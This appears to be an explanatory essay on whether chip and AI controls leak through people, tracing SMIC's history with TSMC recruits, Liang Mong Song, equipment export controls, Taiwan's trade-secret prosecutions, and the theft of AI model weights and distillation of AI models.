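TSMC could not take its shares at once. Taiwanese law barred companies from investing in Chinese chipmakers, and on 10 November the Investment Commission, part of the economics ministry, said it disapproved of the transfer. Two days later its head told the Taipei Times that the commission was reviewing the rules. The companies had agreed that if the approvals did not come through by 30 June 2010, TSMC could tell SMIC to sell the shares to other investors and hand over the proceeds.

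The stake gave TSMC almost no influence. TSMC got no seat on SMIC's board, could not freely buy more shares and had to vote as the board recommended. The main exception was a takeover of SMIC by a foundry based outside mainland China. Morris Chang said that TSMC would be a "passive" shareholder.

IndustryWeek's *Taiwan Semiconductor Takes Stake in China Rival* (2010) reported that Taiwan relaxed its rules in February 2010, TSMC applied in March, and the government announced its approval at the end of June. According to CIOL's *TSMC to take stake in SMIC*, the ministry said the stake did not conflict with the need to keep a technological lead over China and protect Taiwanese workers. Five years earlier, the same ministry had fined Richard Chang for investing in SMIC. The delay may have helped TSMC, because SMIC's share price had risen to between HK$0.64 and HK$0.69 by the first half of June,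 making the shares worth about US$150 million.

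## Does the case show that chip and AI controls leak through people?

The argument from SMIC to export controls has four steps:

1. Vital know-how sits in people and process documents as well as in machines.
2. People can lawfully move to a rival, including one abroad.
3. Courts act years after the know-how has moved, and then mostly award money.
4. Controls on goods alone will therefore leak.

SMIC's history up to 2009 supports the first three fairly well. TSMC counted more than 100 of its people at SMIC, the 2005 settlement exempted whatever they remembered, and the California court let production continue. But this was a commercial suit over trade secrets, not export controls. SMIC could also buy most of the machines it wanted, although Washington halted its plan to buy US$1 billion of equipment from Applied Materials in 2005, according to the Taipei Times. The case shows what recruits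 and documents can do for a company that already has the equipment, but not that they can make up for equipment a government withholds.

Writers on chips more often imply than state that the SMIC case shows controls leak through people. The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent* comes closest to stating it. It calls skilled people the one input that sanctions cannot easily block, but doesn't mention SMIC. The Taipei Times retrospective of 2023 recounts the Taiwanese hires and the 2009 ruling as history, then attributes SMIC's recent progress mostly to stockpiled machines and gaps in the controls. Writers on AI seem to use the case even less.

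### The gap after 2009

If TSMC's recipes had been enough to make SMIC its equal, the gap should have closed after the 2009 settlement, which let SMIC keep using them. It stayed at around four years:

| Process node | TSMC in volume | SMIC in production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometres | 2011 | 2015 | About 4 years |
| 16 or 14 nanometres | 2015 | 2019 | About 4 years |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | 2021 (a cryptocurrency-mining chip) to 2023 (Huawei's phone chip) | 3 to 5 years |

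The trade secrets in the lawsuits can't explain much of SMIC's later progress. They covered nodes of 0.13 micron and larger, and some slightly smaller ones. To move from 28 to 14 nanometres, SMIC also had to switch from flat transistors to fin-shaped ones, which need different manufacturing steps. The old recipes may have helped indirectly, by giving SMIC early revenue and letting its staff learn on working production lines.

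Liang Mong Song is a better example of know-how that moved with a person. He worked on TSMC's most advanced processes from 1992 until he left in 2009, after the company passed him over for promotion. He then went to South Korea, taught at a university with ties to Samsung and became a Samsung executive in 2011. More than 20 colleagues reportedly went with him. Samsung was struggling to move from 28 to 20 nanometres, and Liang urged it to skip 20 and go straight to 14. Samsung reached mass production about half a year before TSMC.

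TSMC sued Liang in 2011. It argued that even if he leaked no secrets, he could save Samsung time and money by telling it which direction to take. A Taiwanese court first ruled for Liang, because his non-compete period had expired and he had a right to work. TSMC won on appeal, and Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, but by then Samsung was already making the chips.

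SMIC hired Liang in 2017 as co-chief executive. Its yields improved, 14-nanometre production began two years later, and he wrote in a letter in late 2020 that his team had finished developing a 7-nanometre process. He again influenced the company's direction, pushing for smaller chips when some executives and shareholders preferred older, profitable ones. His TSMC secrets would have been eight years old when he arrived, so his judgement was probably worth more to SMIC than any document he could have brought. SMIC progressed faster under him, but TSMC also continued to advance.

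### Machines, money and the Huawei chip

SMIC made Huawei's 2023 processor on deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market. SMIC has been unable to buy the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print circuit patterns with light of a shorter wavelength. A fab can still make very fine patterns with DUV by printing a single layer in several passes, though this takes more steps and leaves more room for error. TSMC had made its first 7-nanometre chips this way, so SMIC knew the method worked.

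SMIC had stockpiled the machines for years. The United States put SMIC on a trade blacklist in December 2020 but kept granting licences to some of its suppliers. In October 2022 Washington restricted equipment for Chinese fabs working at 14 nanometres or below, then took months to get the Dutch and Japanese governments to join. The Taipei Times reported that ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling in the meantime. Most of the machines can also make older chips that the rules allow, which complicates enforcement.

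State money mattered too. The Big Fund, China's main chip investment vehicle, backed SMIC. This backing probably made it easier for SMIC to buy machines early and to put up with low yields that a company dependent on private investors might not have survived.

No one can divide the credit precisely, but SMIC's progress since 2023 gives some indication. The company could still hire engineers and raise money, but it could not buy EUV machines. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC's newest process, used in another Huawei phone chip, improved on its 7-nanometre one but fell well short of the 5-nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung had introduced around 2020. TSMC was by then starting production at 2 nanometres. This suggests that equipment now limits SMIC more than engineers or money do. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president, had told the Taipei Times that SMIC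 should be able to reach 5 nanometres with the machines it already had, so the limit may be cost and volume more than physical possibility.

The controls can't take credit for the whole gap, though, since SMIC was already about four years behind before the 2020 blacklisting.

Goods have leaked as well. A network of shell companies got several million chips from TSMC, apparently for Huawei, before the authorities shut it down in 2024, according to TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025), a summary of an interview with Miller. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* says outsiders do not know how many of Huawei's 910B AI chips SMIC made and how many came illegally from TSMC. If most came from TSMC, that would be bad news for enforcement, but it would also mean that SMIC is struggling to make them. The assessment forecasts that China will not make a chip as good as Nvidia's H100,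 a 2022 product, until late 2027.

### How many engineers does it take?

Miller gave that interview in July 2025 to TBPN, a technology talk show. According to the summary, he put SMIC five to six years behind TSMC in making processors at quality and at scale. He also attributed much of SMIC's progress over the previous decade to engineers recruited from Western, Taiwanese and Singaporean companies. This strongly supports the idea that know-how moves with people, but he thought a rival would need a large number of engineers. A fab that lacks even 10% of the knowledge it needs produces chips that don't work, and TSMC needed hundreds of Taiwanese engineers to start its Arizona factory, on a process two generations behind its best.

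The Next Web takes nearly the opposite view, that hiring one senior process engineer can transfer years of know-how "in a single contract". Liang's career seems to support this, though both of his new employers already had factories and large engineering teams. One person can tell such a company what to try next, but making thousands of steps work together takes many more people.

Soviet chipmaking, as Miller describes it in *Chip War*, is a useful comparison. The Soviet Union stayed about half a decade behind the United States despite its stolen designs and Western machines. It also had some foreign talent, including Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, American engineers who had defected and who helped persuade its leaders to build a microelectronics centre near Moscow. But two defectors could not stay current with an industry they had left, and the Soviets could only start copying each new chip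 after the Americans had finished it.

SMIC's estimated lag is about as long as that of Soviet chipmakers, but its position is much stronger. It bought most of its machines lawfully, along with parts and service, hired experienced staff in large numbers and learned from demanding foreign customers. Its sales reached about US$8 billion in 2024, while Soviet chipmakers never built a comparable business abroad. So both a failing industry and a successful one can be five years behind. Whether SMIC's lag means that controls have "leaked" depends on their purpose. They could count as a success if they were meant to keep SMIC some years behind, but they have already failed if they were meant to deny it 7-nanometre chips altogether.

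Controls on machines can also restrict know-how. In Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, an interview about the 2022 controls, Miller said that ASML's on-site staff are critical to running its most advanced machines. A fab that can't buy the machines doesn't get their help either. He expected the controls to discourage the transfer of expertise more broadly.

### Rules aimed at people

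Since October 2022, the United States has restricted people directly by requiring "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at Chinese fabs, even if no American goods are involved. The term covers US citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. Within days of the rule's introduction, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Richard Chang, as a US citizen, would need a licence to run an advanced fab in China today, though the technology on SMIC's early production lines would be far too old for the rule to apply. The rule does not cover a Taiwanese engineer in Shanghai who has no American passport or green card.

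Taiwan relies more on criminal law. In 2013 it made trade-secret theft a specific crime, with up to ten years in prison for those who intend to use the secrets in mainland China or elsewhere abroad. In 2022 it amended its National Security Act to protect "national core" technologies, including chipmaking processes more advanced than 14 nanometres. Authorities raided ten companies with suspected mainland ties in the last week of May 2022, according to Winston & Strawn's *Taiwan’s MOJ Raids 10 Chinese Tech Companies for Local Talent Poaching* (2022).

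Prosecutors first used the new provisions in August 2025, over an alleged attempt by current and former TSMC employees to leak data on the company's 2-nanometre process. They later charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit with failing to prevent the theft. The alleged leak did not involve a Chinese chipmaker.

In July 2026 prosecutors brought what they called the first case under the Act over an attempt to leak such technology to China. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (2026) reported that a former TSMC deputy manager allegedly copied 21 confidential documents and took them home to study. Prosecutors are seeking up to seven years in prison. They say he was helping to set up a semiconductor materials company in China with a man who took orders from a Chinese military body. According to prosecutors, he had also drafted a "Blue Ocean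 Plan" to recruit staff from Taiwan's chip industry. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026) also mentions one defendant, but Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, counts four.

The alleged plan relied on both copied documents and recruited staff, much as TSMC said SMIC had done. But this time TSMC's monitoring systems flagged the copying, and prosecutors say the company recovered every document before anything reached China. Better internal security may therefore have done more than the threat of prison to prevent a leak.

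Ten days after that indictment, Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of two other former TSMC employees in a trade-secret case, making their sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). In August, prosecutors indicted a former senior engineer at the memory-chip maker Nanya for allegedly filming confidential information to help him get a well-paid job in China (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data*, 2026). TSMC had once accused SMIC of expecting its recruits to bring such information as "presents".

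The law is harder to use against hiring itself. The Taipei Times noted in 2022 that Chinese firms may legally hire Taiwanese engineers. Investigators therefore tend to pursue companies that hide their Chinese ownership or open offices without approval. Between 13 July and 4 August 2026, 330 agents searched 64 locations and questioned 114 people about 17 Chinese companies, including the equipment maker ACM Research Shanghai, as reported in The Standard's *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high tech talent*. None of the companies had been convicted when The Next Web covered the raids. Beijing calls such hiring a normal flow of talent and accuses Taipei of politicising it.

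Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership* reports 166 investigations and at least 36 convictions since 2020. Some cases were presumably still open, so the figures don't give a reliable conviction rate. They are also a poor measure of how much know-how has moved, since they would not include an engineer who lawfully takes a job in Shanghai.

In June 2025 Taiwan also added SMIC and Huawei to its export blacklist. Taiwanese companies now need government approval to ship high-tech products to either company, according to The Sun's *Taiwan raids Chinese firms over chip industry secrets theft*. The listing does not stop an engineer from joining SMIC.

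### The case against hiring limits

A government could close that gap by stopping engineers from taking jobs in China, but most of them have stolen nothing, and they would lose a lot of money because Chinese companies reportedly offer five to ten times the average salary. Liang's first victory in court rested on the same concern. Unlike demanding documents back, keeping an employee's experience from a competitor means restricting where that person can work, which harms honest employees too.

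Engineers who change jobs also spread useful knowledge, as TSMC's early recruits from Silicon Valley did. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce most non-compete agreements had helped Silicon Valley outgrow the technology cluster around Boston, because engineers could carry what they had learned to new companies. An employer loses when they leave, but the region may gain. That argument is weaker when a strategic rival gains instead.

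Even so, a country can use workers' mobility against a rival. In the Noahpinion interview, Miller proposed American visas for chip workers from China. Travel limits can also hurt the country that imposes them. In 2025, Miller said that confiscating passports from researchers at the AI company DeepSeek was bad for China's own talent base.

### Staff, files and outputs in AI

AI companies have know-how similar to a chipmaker's. Experienced researchers know which experiments failed, how to prepare training data and how to keep thousands of processors working together. They can take much of this to a new employer without copying anything. Individuals may also matter more in AI than in chipmaking. Miller contrasted fabs, which need deep specialists at every stage, with AI labs, where a few researchers had reportedly received offers of around US$100 million. If those offers reflect what the researchers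 know, a rival could gain more from one hire in AI than in chips.

Other AI secrets are files, and some are far more useful on their own than a process flow. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them and the software to run them has a working model, while someone who copies a process flow still has to build a fab and tune it. The thief would still need enough processors to run the model, so chip controls would still have some effect. The copy would also fall behind as the original developer trained better models.

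The files in the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, were closer to a process flow. While secretly working with Chinese technology companies, he uploaded confidential Google documents to a personal account. They described the company's AI chips and the systems that connect and manage them. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. US law can therefore punish such copying as a crime, whereas TSMC had to bring a civil suit. But Ding made his last uploads in December 2023, about two years before the verdict, and that is a long time in AI.

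Developers can also learn from a model without hiring anyone or obtaining its files. In distillation, they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model on its answers. The nearest equivalent in chipmaking is taking apart a rival's chip, which is less useful because it doesn't reveal most of the steps used to make the chip. Limits on hiring wouldn't stop distillation, so AI companies have to look for suspicious patterns of use and restrict access.

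On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended it in talks that July as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.
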